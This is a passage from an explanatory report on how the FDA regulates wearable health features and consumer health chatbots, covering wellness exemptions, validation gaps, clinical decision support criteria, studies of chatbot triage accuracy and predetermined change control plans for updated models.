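The letter also covers only the feature "as modified" and excludes any other product or later modification. This could be awkward for software still in development. WHOOP has told users to expect updates that may affect their blood pressure trends, and the FDA did not say whether a retrained model would count as a new modification. WHOOP's competitors cannot rely on the letter and have to apply the guidance themselves.

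### Why a number can escape review when an alert cannot

A WHOOP user may see a blood pressure reading of 138 over 88 in the morning. An Apple Watch user with the same blood pressure may get a message about possible hypertension, or no message. Only Apple's feature needs FDA review, because its message names a disease. Commissioner Makary said on Fox Business that companies could avoid FDA regulation if their products were "simply providing information". Karow sees a new boundary forming between collecting data and interpreting it.

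This makes some sense. A user can check a blood pressure estimate against a cuff at a pharmacy, and may have learned from years of checkups roughly what the numbers mean. An alert about possible hypertension is a conclusion, and the user can't see how the software reached it. People may also be more likely to act on a company's warning than on a number alone.

But a blood pressure estimate contains more medical information than Apple's alert. Anyone who looks up the threshold for high blood pressure, 130 over 80, can draw the conclusion that the company left out. The estimate may also be more dangerous when it is wrong. Apple's feature shows nothing most of the time, whereas a falsely normal estimate reassures the user every morning, in the units a doctor would use. If false reassurance is the main danger, the FDA has exempted the output more likely to cause it.

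### Who checks that a reading is "validated"?

The FDA's main protection against misleading numbers is the validation condition. The guidance gives "manufacturer testing" and "peer-reviewed clinical literature" as examples of how to meet it. It does not specify how many people to test, what to compare the values with, how much error is acceptable or whether the maker must publish the results. The maker also does not have to send the results to the FDA.

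A blood pressure estimate can pass an easy test and still be useless. A wristband that ignored its sensor and repeated the user's last cuff reading would look excellent an hour after calibration, because a resting person's blood pressure usually changes little in that time. It would never detect a rise over the next six months. Cohen and Brady report that most validation of cuffless devices takes place right after calibration, with people at rest. They also note that the International Organization for Standardization has no test protocol for cuffless devices that give occasional readings, so even a conscientious company has no agreed test to use.

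A demanding test would not solve the whole problem. The international standard for automatic cuffs allows an average error of up to 5 points, with a standard deviation of up to 8. If a person's true systolic pressure is 135, above the hypertension threshold of 130, a device that reads 5 points low on average will give readings below 130 half the time. If the device's errors instead average zero and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8, about 27% of its readings will be below 130. Users and doctors therefore need to know the size and direction of a device's errors, which they cannot learn from the word "validated."

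WHOOP's articles give the number of people and nights in its dataset but no error figure. They also don't explain whether WHOOP tested the model on people whose data wasn't used to train it. Apple told the FDA that no person's data appeared in both its training and test sets. WHOOP said in *Blood Pressure Insights for Performance, Sleep, and Recovery*, written while the FDA still objected to the feature, that it had tested the feature internally but that nobody had validated it independently.

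The FDA may have seen more of WHOOP's data during a year of discussions, though its closeout letter doesn't mention validation. For other companies, the policy is circular. A product that displays blood pressure counts as a low-risk wellness product only if its maker has validated the values, but the FDA doesn't intend to examine low-risk wellness products, so in practice the maker decides whether its own testing was good enough.

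The policy may also discourage companies from seeking review. Aktiia, which makes an optical blood pressure monitor for the wrist, obtained 510(k) clearance in 2025, so it can make medical claims that WHOOP can't. But a company that only wants to show customers a daily blood pressure estimate now has much less reason to pay for clearance.

### The laws that still apply

Consumer protection law still covers wellness products, though most of it takes effect after a product is on sale. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive advertising whether or not the product is a medical device. It expects companies to have sound scientific evidence before they make a health claim, including one that an advertisement only implies.

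The FTC has already used this power against a blood pressure app. Aura Labs sold Instant Blood Pressure, which estimated blood pressure when users put a finger over the phone's camera and held the phone against their chest. In *Validation of the Instant Blood Pressure Smartphone App* (2016), Timothy Plante and colleagues tested it on 85 adults and found that it missed about 78% of those with blood pressure in the hypertensive range. The FTC alleged that Aura had falsely advertised the app to be as accurate as a cuff. In a settlement announced in December 2016, Aura agreed to stop making unsupported claims. The order included a judgment of about $596,000, which the FTC suspended because the company couldn't pay.

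By then the app had been off the market for more than a year, and tens of thousands of people had bought it. The Supreme Court has since weakened the FTC's powers, ruling in 2021 that the agency could not use its usual route through the courts to recover money for consumers. The FTC would also find it harder to act against a wellness company than against Aura, because a company that stays within the FDA's policy must avoid claims of clinical accuracy, which are the claims the FTC could most easily disprove. The FTC could still argue that a precise-looking number implies accuracy.

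HIPAA, the main federal medical privacy law, covers health care providers and insurers but usually not companies that sell wristbands. The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule fills part of this gap. It requires the makers of many health apps and connected devices to notify their users and the FTC of a breach, which includes sharing data without permission as well as theft by hackers. The rule does not cover the accuracy of readings. In its first case under the rule, in 2023, the FTC obtained a $1.5 million penalty from GoodRx, a prescription discount service that had shared users' health information with Facebook and Google.

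The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) handles physical hazards in consumer products. Companies must promptly tell it about defects that could cause serious injury. Fitbit recalled its Ionic smartwatch in 2022 after dozens of users reported burns from overheating batteries. In January 2025, it agreed to pay a $12.25 million penalty for not reporting the problem immediately.

It is much less clear that the CPSC could act on a misleading blood pressure estimate. The law generally excludes medical devices from the commission's authority over consumer products, as the FDA notes in the 2026 guidance. The FDA never withdrew its view that WHOOP's feature was a device. If that view is correct, the feature could be outside the CPSC's usual authority while the FDA takes no action on it.

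An injured person can also sue under state product liability law, and may recover damages if the product's design was defective or its warnings were inadequate. Courts disagree about how far this law applies to software. A WHOOP user would probably find causation hardest to prove. Someone who had a stroke would have to show that the estimates were wrong, that relying on them delayed treatment, and that earlier treatment would probably have prevented the stroke. Customers who claim only that they paid too much can sue under consumer protection laws without proving an injury. Karow cites a class action complaint against WHOOP, *Rowe v. Whoop*, from November 2025. Such cases can force a company to disclose internal test results that regulators never requested.

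### What makers no longer have to do

Device rules also apply after a product goes on sale, and the wellness policy removes those duties along with premarket review:

| | Apple's hypertension notification | WHOOP's modified blood pressure feature |
|---|---|---|
| What the user sees | A notice of possible hypertension | A daily blood pressure estimate |
| Evidence before sale | Clinical study reviewed by the FDA | The maker's own validation |
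| Accuracy figures | Public | The policy does not require publication |
| Testing of users' understanding | Part of the FDA's review | Not required |
| Reports of serious injuries to the FDA | Mandatory | Not enforced |
| Quality-system rules | Mandatory | Not enforced |

Suppose a software update makes blood pressure estimates six points too low. Under the quality-system rules, the maker of a medical device must review and approve a design change before releasing it and keep a record of what changed. If customers complain that the app's readings no longer match their cuffs, the maker must investigate and correct the cause. It must also tell the FDA, usually within 30 days, if it learns that the device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or that the device malfunctioned in a way that could contribute to one if it happened again. Other companies and researchers can search most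 of those reports in a public database.

These duties would not catch every case. A man who has a stroke after two years of falsely normal readings may never suspect his wristband, so the maker may have nothing to report. But a systematic error would probably produce many complaints before anyone linked it to a stroke. A responsible wellness company may investigate such complaints just as carefully, and users can report problems to the FDA voluntarily. The FDA has said, though, that it doesn't intend to enforce the rules that would require the company to act.

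The FDA's dispute with Owlet, which sold a "smart sock" that tracked babies' pulse and blood oxygen, ended differently. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Warning Letter to Fitness Wearable Sponsor Signals Increased Agency Focus* says the agency had told Owlet since 2016 that the sock was a medical device, but did not send a warning letter until October 2021. Owlet then took the sock off the market. Fierce Biotech's *Following the Apple Watch's hypertension clearance, FDA warns public* reports that the company obtained authorization for two successor products about two years later. Parents could buy the original for at least five years after the FDA first objected, but the successors went through review and must meet the full requirements for medical devices. The original sock would probably fail the 2026 wellness test too, because it alerted parents immediately when a baby's readings left a preset "safe"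 zone.

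## Health chatbots and the test of intended use

Apple's heartbeat notification has one input, the timing of the wearer's pulse, and one output, an alert that either appears or doesn't. Apple claims only that an alert means possible atrial fibrillation. The FDA could therefore judge the feature largely on one study.

Users can type anything they like into a chatbot built on a large language model. The model calculates how probable each possible next word or fragment is, given the text so far, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The same procedure produces both sleep advice and diagnoses. Because the software usually picks with some randomness, the same question can get different answers.

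In *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a discussion paper for its outside advisers on digital health, the FDA wrote that it is difficult to confirm "the bounds of a device's intended use" when nobody is sure what the product might produce. Without those bounds, the agency can't easily assign a risk class or decide what evidence to require. The FDA also wrote that foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run, are not generally intended as devices, though applications built on them may be. ChatGPT fits this scheme badly because OpenAI makes both the model and the application, and people use the application for almost everything.

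### From sleep advice to chest pain

Suppose a 58-year-old woman has connected her watch data to a chatbot. She asks how to sleep better, and it suggests less caffeine and a regular bedtime. She mentions waking at night, and it points out that her resting heart rate has risen over the past month. When she asks what can cause that, it lists causes including stress, alcohol, infection and thyroid disease. Then she writes that her chest has felt tight since dinner and her jaw aches, and asks whether she needs the emergency room or can wait until morning. The chatbot answers that reflux is the most likely cause and that she can see her doctor later in the week.

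If a company sold each of these functions as a separate product, the FDA would probably classify them as follows:

| What the software does | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests better sleep habits | Not a device | Lifestyle advice unrelated to disease |
| Reports a rise in resting heart rate | General wellness product | Names no disease and guides no treatment |
| Lists common causes of a faster pulse | Not a device | General reference information |
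| Decides that her chest pain is probably reflux and can wait | Device | A conclusion about one person's possible disease |

A health chatbot crosses the FDA's line between wellness products and medical devices when it applies medical knowledge to a user's symptoms and reaches a conclusion about her. Good advice would cross it too, such as telling a user with chest tightness and jaw pain that these symptoms can mean a heart attack and that she should call 911.

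A device function doesn't always need premarket review. The FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* lists software for which the agency uses enforcement discretion, meaning that it doesn't intend to enforce device requirements. One entry covers questionnaires that use a person's signs and symptoms to recommend the right type of health care facility. The woman asked for something close to this. But the FDA wrote the entry years before today's chatbots, when a developer could check every path through a questionnaire.

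*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), another FDA document, supports the opposite conclusion. It lists software on which the agency intends to focus its oversight, including a program that analyzes heart rate and other signals from wearables to monitor whether a person is having a heart attack. The chatbot's answer resembles the questionnaire if it relied only on what the woman typed, and the heart attack monitor if her watch data influenced it. Even the maker of a language model may be unable to tell whether the watch data influenced the answer.

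A disclaimer has a limited effect. OpenAI's help page, *Health in ChatGPT*, describes the health feature as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" and tells users to seek immediate professional help for urgent symptoms. Legally, the first statement is evidence of what OpenAI intends, but the FDA must weigh it against the product's design and the company's other claims. The second is sensible advice, but users can follow it only if they know which symptoms are urgent, and the woman was asking the chatbot because she didn't know.

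OpenAI's safety work might even count against it. *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports "meaningful gains in recognizing when urgent care may be needed" and describes work with hundreds of physicians on evaluations that include "appropriate escalation". The FDA could argue that a company that trains a model to recognize emergencies intends people to use it for that purpose. If that argument succeeded, the result would be perverse, because a company that made no such effort would look less like a device maker while selling a more dangerous product.

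### The exclusion for clinical decision support

Section 520(o)(1)(E), another of the exclusions that Congress added in 2016, covers some clinical decision support, meaning software that informs decisions about a patient's care. The software must meet all four of the section's criteria. A chatbot's chances depend heavily on who is using it:

| Criterion | Chatbot advising a doctor | Chatbot advising a patient |
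|---|---|---|
| 1. It does not analyze medical images, or signals or patterns from sensors and lab instruments | Met if the doctor types in findings; not met if the software reads an ECG trace | Met for typed symptoms; probably not for a stream of medical sensor data |
| 2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or guidelines | Usually met | Usually met |
| 3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional | Met if it offers options and does not direct the doctor | Not met |
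| 4. The professional can review the basis for each recommendation and need not rely mainly on the software | Difficult, and not met in emergencies | Not met |

Software that analyzes wearable data for medical purposes usually fails criterion 1. The FDA counts repeated measurements as a "pattern", so it treats readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern rather than as medical information, which is how it treats a single laboratory glucose result. Its examples of devices include software that examines just five consecutive heartbeat intervals and recommends follow-up testing for a possible irregular rhythm.

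Criterion 4 is hard for any machine-learning model to meet. The FDA recommends that makers describe in plain language how they developed the algorithm, what data they used and how it performed in clinical studies. One of its examples is software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The maker trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, but it is still a device because the maker doesn't adequately disclose the inputs, the independence of the test data or the variables that mattered most. It helps if a chatbot cites a guideline for the doctor to read, but the citation doesn't prove that the chatbot based its answer on the guideline. Developers of large models also often can't know everything in their training data.

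The FDA also thinks a professional facing an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to check the software's reasoning. It cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestions, which gets worse under time pressure. Advice about a possible heart attack would therefore fail criterion 4 even if a cardiologist were reading it.

The January 2026 guidance relaxed the policy on software that gives a single recommendation. Such software doesn't satisfy criterion 3 as the FDA reads it, but the agency now plans to exercise enforcement discretion if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A program may, for example, give a doctor one diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events can also qualify, but not if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours.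 Lawyers disagree about how much this changes. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes a more hands-off approach, while Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds no fundamental deregulatory shift. Covington's reading is more accurate for consumer chatbots, because the guidance still limits the policy to software for health care professionals.

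The FDA says that software functions that give recommendations to patients or caregivers "meet the definition of a device". This skips a step, because a product that doesn't qualify for an exclusion is a device only if it also meets the ordinary definition, including the part about intent. OpenAI could argue that its product doesn't meet that definition. The FDA also promises to apply its existing policies to patient software, including the wellness policy and the one that covers symptom questionnaires.

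Congress had a good reason to limit the exclusion, since a doctor is much better placed than a patient to notice bad advice. But in practice, the version of ChatGPT that patients use faces no more review than the separate versions OpenAI sells to clinicians and health care organizations. If a doctor describes a tired patient and gets a list of possible causes, the software may qualify for the exclusion. If the patient types the same description and gets a conclusion about their own case, the function could be a device, although the patient's version carries a disclaimer.

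### When one product has many functions

The FDA policy *Multiple Function Device Products* (2020) covers products that mix device and non-device functions. It defines a function as a distinct purpose of the product. The maker first identifies which functions are devices that need review, then assesses whether the other functions could make those devices less safe or effective. If a watch's sleep tracker used so much processing power that the heartbeat feature missed recordings, the maker would have to address this in its submission.

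Regulating one function of a product separately from the rest works when engineers can separate the functions. Apple can change how it calculates a sleep score without touching the heartbeat algorithm. In a chatbot, the same parameters produce advice about caffeine and chest pain, so retraining the model to be more reassuring about insomnia might also make it more reassuring about chest pain. If the FDA treated the advice about chest pain as a device function, it would have to consider the effect of nearly everything else the model does.

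A company could separate the functions by having one program detect symptoms and transfer those conversations to a reviewed triage tool. That would give the FDA something to test, but the first program would have to treat a passing mention of an aching jaw as a symptom.

OpenAI has moved in the opposite direction. *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (January 2026) described a separate space with its own memory and stored files. OpenAI then found that more than 70% of health conversations among people with access took place outside that space. Since the US launch on July 23, ChatGPT has been able to use connected health data in any conversation, if the user permits it. This is more convenient and probably safer when, for example, ChatGPT knows about a food allergy while suggesting recipes. But the FDA can no longer identify one part of the product as the health function.

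### How companies present their health assistants

OpenAI's descriptions of Health give mixed evidence of its intended use, much as WHOOP's did for its product. OpenAI says Health helps users understand test results, follow changes over time and prepare for appointments, and that it supports medical care rather than replacing it. Most of this sounds like education. But OpenAI also invites users to connect medical records, medication lists and Apple Health data, and it promotes one model as its strongest yet for health. Its launch announcement includes a testimonial from a user with several overlapping medical problems, who said ChatGPT helped reveal "the bigger pattern" behind separate diagnoses and imaging results. A testimonial that a company publishes can be evidence of a product's intended use.

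ChatGPT may also send updates unprompted, for instance when it detects a new trend in a user's Apple Health data. These updates resemble the usual-range notice discussed earlier, and whether they count as wellness features depends on their wording. A company can easily apply the FDA's limits on such notices to one approved sentence, but a language model composes new wording each time, so OpenAI would have to ensure that its model never calls a reading abnormal or names a disease.

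A chatbot can also provide an interpretation that another company has removed from its own product. WHOOP's wristband sends data to ChatGPT through Apple Health, though not every measurement transfers. If a blood pressure estimate does transfer, the user can ask ChatGPT whether 138 over 88 is high. WHOOP took out labels that answered that question while it was trying to satisfy the FDA.

Other companies use similar language. In January 2026 Anthropic let paying US subscribers connect health records to its chatbot, Claude, and said Claude would add disclaimers and direct people to professionals. When Microsoft launched Copilot Health in March, it said the product was not intended to diagnose or treat disease. Google presents its AI health coach for Fitbit users mainly as help with fitness and sleep.

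These are very widely used products. OpenAI reported 230 million people a week asking ChatGPT about health in January 2026 and more than 300 million in July. In November it extended the health feature to Android and Mac, according to Ubergizmo's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Health To Mac, Android, And More Platforms* (2026). The FDA appears to have taken no public action against any of these assistants. Its August discussion paper on generative AI drew hundreds of comments, as Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

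### The language-model product that the FDA cleared

UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin, shows how much a company has to narrow a conversational product to fit a device category. The FDA cleared the app (K253281) on December 23, 2025, and six months later the company announced that the app used "patient-facing large language models" (Innolitics, *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, 2026).

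A doctor prescribes UpDoc and sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets and the rules for adjusting the dose. The patient reports glucose readings, meals and symptoms by voice or text, and the app replies with instructions from the doctor's plan. The language model handles the conversation while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose, according to *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, by the law firm Steptoe. The FDA's database accordingly classifies UpDoc as a drug dose calculator.

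The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for the app refers to a "Conversation Service" without mentioning a language model, and lists clinical studies as "not applicable". The FDA relied on software testing, studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the app safely, and similarity to an earlier insulin program called d-Nav. It also authorized a plan for future changes, all of which must keep the dosing logic deterministic, meaning the same inputs always give the same dose.

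This design removes the greatest danger, a model that invents a dose. A misheard glucose reading can still lead to the wrong dose, even if the calculation is correct. Engineers can easily test for that error by comparing what the patient said with what the software recorded, but nobody can check advice on chest pain that way.

UpDoc is weak evidence that the FDA can review health chatbots in general, because it does one task for one disease and a doctor makes the main decisions in advance. It does show that a company can put a language model in a medical device if the model doesn't make the medical decision.

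### What happens when people ask chatbots for medical advice

In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) gave GPT-4 and Llama-3 the FDA's criteria for decision support that is not a device, told the models to stay within them, and then asked for preventive advice and for help with medical emergencies. Both models stayed within the criteria when giving preventive advice. In the emergencies, all of GPT-4's responses and 52% of Llama-3's were device-like after a single set of instructions.

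"Device-like" describes a kind of answer, whether good or bad. Telling a bystander to begin CPR is device-like because it is a specific, urgent instruction, and it is also what the bystander needs. Companies therefore can't solve the problem by training models to avoid device-like answers. The models in this study are several generations old, but there is little reason to expect more capable ones to give less specific advice.

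Bean and colleagues studied whether chatbots help ordinary people make better decisions. They randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they would normally use at home. Each participant read scenarios written by doctors, decided what kind of care each called for, and named conditions that might explain it.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
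|---|---|---|
| The models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure. Some left out important details, and others didn't use a correct suggestion. Two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in similar words, but one received advice from the model to lie down in a dark room and the other received advice to get emergency care.

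The FDA's user testing is meant to catch this failure. A company that tested only its model's medical knowledge would have missed most of the problem. The models in this experiment are also old, and newer ones may ask better follow-up questions. But the gap between the two rows is so large that a higher score for the model alone wouldn't establish that its users are safer.

Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York published one of the first independent tests of a dedicated consumer health chatbot. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) used 60 scenarios written by clinicians, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's sex or what relatives had said, for 960 responses in total. ChatGPT Health recognized textbook emergencies such as stroke. But it recommended less urgent care in 52% of the cases that doctors considered emergencies,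 including for diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. When friends or family played down the symptoms, its recommendations in borderline cases were much more likely to change, usually to less urgent care.

A reply, *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure in the assessment of consumer health AI* (2026), attributed much of the failure to the test. The Mount Sinai prompts made the chatbot choose one of four letters and discouraged it from asking questions. The reply tested five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 17 scenarios. Messages written the way patients write raised accuracy by 6.4 percentage points. Some models that picked the wrong letter recommended emergency care when they could answer freely.

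The 52% figure is therefore probably too high for ordinary use. The reply doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is reliable, though, because its researchers tested the underlying models and not the product. OpenAI has since replaced those models. It reports that every GPT-5.6 model beat GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional, its own test of difficult health tasks. That test also measures the model and not what people do with the answer.

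Even a low error rate matters at this scale. If one in a thousand of ChatGPT's 300 million weekly health users had an emergency, and the chatbot wrongly reassured 5% of them, that would be 15,000 people a week. These rates are invented. Some of those people would have stayed at home anyway, and others with an emergency go to hospital only because a chatbot told them to. Researchers would have to follow what users did next to find out whether chatbots keep more people with emergencies away from hospital than they send there.

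### Therapy, companionship and state law

Zuckerman objects that the line between wellness products and medical devices fits mental health poorly. The objection is especially strong for chatbots, because the same conversation can be stress relief for one person and treatment for another.

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed generative AI for mental health on November 6, 2025. The FDA had not authorized any such device. The agency asked the committee to consider a hypothetical prescription chatbot that treats adults with major depression, then versions available without a prescription or for children. Members saw a possible benefit for people who can't get a therapist, but worried about missed signs of suicidal thinking and wanted a human to be able to step in. They were more cautious about the versions without a clinician.

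There is some evidence that therapy chatbots can help. In a 2025 trial at Dartmouth, researchers randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders either to use Therabot, a generative chatbot built for therapy, or to join a waiting list. Among participants with depression, symptoms fell by 51% on average in the Therabot group, considerably more than in the waiting-list group. But comparison with a waiting list is a weak test, and the researchers monitored the conversations for safety, which nobody does for most users of general chatbots.

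The cost of FDA review can discourage companies from making medical claims. Woebot, whose therapy chatbot used mostly scripted replies, closed its app in June 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, told STAT that this was largely because of the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. Woebot's users could turn to a general chatbot, whose maker had met none of those requirements.

Some states have passed their own laws. Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, passed in August 2025, bars companies from offering or advertising therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides the service. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative work and, if the client agrees, for tasks such as preparing notes, but they may not let it make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy. Violators can be fined up to $10,000 per violation. Nevada bars AI providers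 from claiming that their systems can provide mental health care. Utah allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI, and restricts how their makers use what people tell the chatbots.

The Illinois law is much stricter than the FDA's policy, since it bans a service that the FDA might one day authorize. But it exempts self-help materials and educational resources that don't purport to offer therapy. Claims therefore matter under this law too, and the maker of a general assistant can reasonably argue that the law doesn't cover it if the company never mentions therapy. The people most at risk may be using such an assistant. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege that their son began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided in it about killing himself.

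### A reference book or a medical device?

Defenders of light regulation compare a general assistant to a medical encyclopedia. The FDA doesn't treat electronic textbooks as devices, even though people use them to diagnose themselves, and it doesn't review search engines. A chatbot gives people the same kind of information in a form they can understand, often at night or in places with few doctors. If every product that could answer a medical question needed review, companies might block such questions, and people would go back to searching the web. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce insists that the word "device" should not cover tools outside the statutory definition, which depends primarily on intent.

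On the other side, Quincy Martin, a student fellow at Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, argues that ChatGPT Health is already an unregulated medical device and that the FDA should be obliged to act. Martin argues that its intended use includes diagnosing from symptoms and referring people to care, despite the disclaimer, and that OpenAI has no real safeguards against people using it that way on a large scale. OpenAI could hardly claim not to know about that use, since it publishes the number of health users.

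The encyclopedia comparison is convincing for the early part of the woman's conversation, because a book can also list the causes of chest pain. But a book leaves the reader to decide which cause applies, and the chatbot decided for her, possibly using her heart rate and medical history. The comparison gets weaker as a company connects more personal data, so Martin's argument fits ChatGPT with connected records better than it fits a chatbot that has no data about the user.

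Judging products by function is also seriously difficult when the product is a general assistant, which has no fixed list of functions to review. Martin would accept a chatbot with a sufficiently restrictive design, presumably one that refuses to diagnose. Refusing does little harm to a user with a sore knee. In an emergency, however, the chatbot has to judge that the symptoms are dangerous before it can tell someone to call an ambulance, and a restrictive design would remove that function.

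## Models that change after they are released

OpenAI has already replaced the models whose medical advice researchers tested in 2026, so the test results describe software most ChatGPT users no longer have. The FDA's premarket review has a similar limitation because the agency examines evidence about one version of a device. After an update, that evidence is useful only if the new version performs about as well as the old one.

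It is fairly safe to assume that most devices will rarely change after release, because changing a device like a pacemaker means redesigning a part and altering a production line. Software is faster and easier to update, as Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) point out in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. Apple, for example, can send new parameters to millions of watches overnight.

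### When a change needs a new 510(k)

FDA rules require a new 510(k) for a major change to a cleared device's intended use. They also require one for any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, according to a 2023 FDA letter to Apple that Innolitics has republished. "Affect" covers improvements too, so a company can't skip review just because it expects the new version to be better.

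The maker decides whether a change is significant. If it wrongly decides not to file, the changed device becomes "adulterated" and "misbranded", the same terms the FDA used against WHOOP. Even minor changes must follow the quality-system rules on approving and recording design changes. The FDA updated these rules in February 2026 to incorporate an international standard, ISO 13485, as AABB's *FDA Implements Quality Management System Regulation for Medical Devices* (2026) reports.

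Version 2.0 of Apple's heartbeat notification, cleared in October 2021, is a clear example of a change that needed review. Its intended use had not changed since 2018, but Apple had switched to a neural network for classifying pulse recordings. Innolitics' *IRNF App* contains the public summary. In Apple's new study, 573 people wore a watch and an ECG patch for up to 13 days, and 432 of them contributed to the main analysis. The feature notified 124 of the 140 people with AFib (88.6%) and sent no alert to 290 of the 292 without it (99.3%).

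Unlike the 2018 sub-study, this one included people who had never had an alert, so it could measure missed cases. The 88.6% sensitivity may still overstate how well the feature detects AFib in ordinary users, because some participants had already been diagnosed and may have longer episodes than people whose AFib nobody has noticed. Apple also ran the old and new algorithms on the same sensor data and showed that the new one was not meaningfully worse, though the summary doesn't include the old one's sensitivity and specificity. Apple reused its original user testing because the interface and intended users had not changed. The FDA cleared the new version in 73 days.

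### Four ways performance can change

Apple knew it was replacing the algorithm and could test the new one first. A model's performance can also change without the maker doing anything.

| Change | Example | Does the device maker release a new version? |
|---|---|---|
| Planned retraining | Apple retrains its pulse classifier on more recordings | Yes |
| Continuous learning in use | A watch adjusts its classifier whenever its wearer dismisses an alert | No |
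| Shift in users or sensors | Younger people start buying the watch | No |
| Supplier's update | An AI company replaces the foundation model inside another company's medical app | Not necessarily |

Planned retraining fits premarket review best because the maker trains, tests and locks each new version before releasing it, so reviewers always have a finished product to examine.

A continuously learning model keeps changing after release, so two watches that left the factory with identical software could behave differently a year later. The model could also learn the wrong thing. If people dismiss alerts because they find them annoying, it may learn to send fewer alerts of every kind, including correct ones. The FDA wrote in November 2024 that it had not yet authorized any "unlocked" AI device, meaning one that keeps learning in use.

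A locked model can become much less useful when its mix of users changes. In the earlier worked example, 89% of alerts were correct among users with a high rate of AFib, but only 24% among users with a low rate. If a company began selling mainly to young people, its share of correct alerts could fall toward the lower figure. Because the code had not changed, the rule on software changes would not require the company to file anything.

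New hardware can have a similar effect. Apple's 2021 filing listed the Apple Watch Series 3, 4, 5 and SE as compatible with version 2.0, while its 2023 filing covered Series 3 to 8, the SE and the Ultra. If a newer watch has a different optical sensor, the same heartbeat may produce a slightly different signal, and the model may classify it differently.

A supplier's update is the hardest of these changes for a device maker to manage. Suppose a company builds a triage app on another firm's foundation model and tests it on thousands of conversations. If the supplier then replaces the model, the test results no longer apply to the app. The FDA noted that device makers may have very limited control over a foundation model and may struggle to learn what data its developer used. A change in that data could bias the device's performance or affect its intended use. Under existing FDA guidance on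 off-the-shelf software, the device maker is still responsible.

Some suppliers let customers stay on a fixed version of a model for a limited time, so the device maker can test the replacement before switching. This makes the supplier's update much more like planned retraining.

### Planning changes in advance

The FDA handles planned retraining through a predetermined change control plan, or PCCP. The maker describes its future changes when it submits the device for review. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission.

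The FDA proposed predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) for AI software in a 2019 discussion paper. Congress gave them a firm legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA published final guidance on PCCPs for AI devices in December 2024, and the latest version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) reports that the guidance covers all three routes to market and includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new submission. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* also lists a planned final guidance on PCCPs for medical devices generally.

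The December 2024 text, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), recommends three parts:

1. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the maker intends to make.
2. The modification protocol explains how the maker will develop, test and release them. It covers the handling of data, retraining, the evaluation of performance and the procedure for updates.
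3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will reduce the risks.

A plan to "improve the model using new data" would fail on the first part because it doesn't identify a testable change.

Under section 515C (section 360e-4 in the U.S. Code), a device cleared through a 510(k) must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, and it must remain substantially equivalent to the earlier device its clearance was based on. A company therefore can't release a weak model on the promise that later training will fix it. The FDA may also set performance requirements for the changed versions and require the maker to notify people if the device stops working as intended.

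The section also requires a later company seeking 510(k) clearance to compare its product only with the version of an earlier device that the FDA reviewed, not with versions the maker changed under its plan. Otherwise a competitor could base its clearance on software the agency had never examined.

### What Apple's plan permits

Apple obtained a PCCP for version 2.0 of its heartbeat notification in July 2023 (K231173). The software was identical to the version already on sale, and the plan was the only thing Apple added. The summary that Innolitics republished describes the permitted changes:

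| Algorithm | What Apple may change | What must match version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier for single pulse recordings | The threshold for labeling a recording as AFib; the parameters, by retraining on additional data | Sensitivity and specificity |
| Confirmation cycle | The number of irregular recordings needed for an alert; the time allowed for collecting them | Positive predictive value |

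Apple may not change the type of input or output, the intended use, or the classifier's architecture and number of parameters. A change to one algorithm must not affect the other. Apple must lock every new version before release, and the plan does not allow continuous learning.

Even a permitted kind of change can greatly increase false alerts. Suppose Apple relaxed the original rule of five irregular recordings out of six to four out of five. Under the earlier assumptions of independent recordings and a classifier that is wrong one time in ten, the chance that a cycle begun by mistake leads to a false alert would rise from about 1 in 2,200 to 1 in 270. The chance of an alert for someone in continuous AFib would rise only from 92% to 95%. The comparison of positive predictive value should reveal this, since a larger share of alerts would be false.

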